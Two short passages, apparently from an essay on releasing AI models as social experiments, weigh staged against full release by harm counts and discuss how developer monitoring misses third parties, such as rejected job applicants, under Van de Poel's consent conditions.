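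The small trial reduces harm only after the first case appears. If the developer then needs three days to withdraw the model, about three more people will be harmed in the small trial and about 300 in the full release, so gradual release helps most when correction is slow. The calculation assumes that the developer recognises the fault from a single case, which is optimistic when the harm is ambiguous, as with bad advice about a marriage.

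A developer's monitoring software cannot flag harm to people who have no conversation with the model, such as a job applicant it helped reject. The screening company might find the problem if it compared rejection rates. The applicant is still part of the experiment, probably without knowing it, and cannot withdraw. Van de Poel's conditions would rule this out, or at least require someone with democratic authority to approve it. A developer that reviews its own releases meets the conditions about learning and stopping more easily than those about consent.
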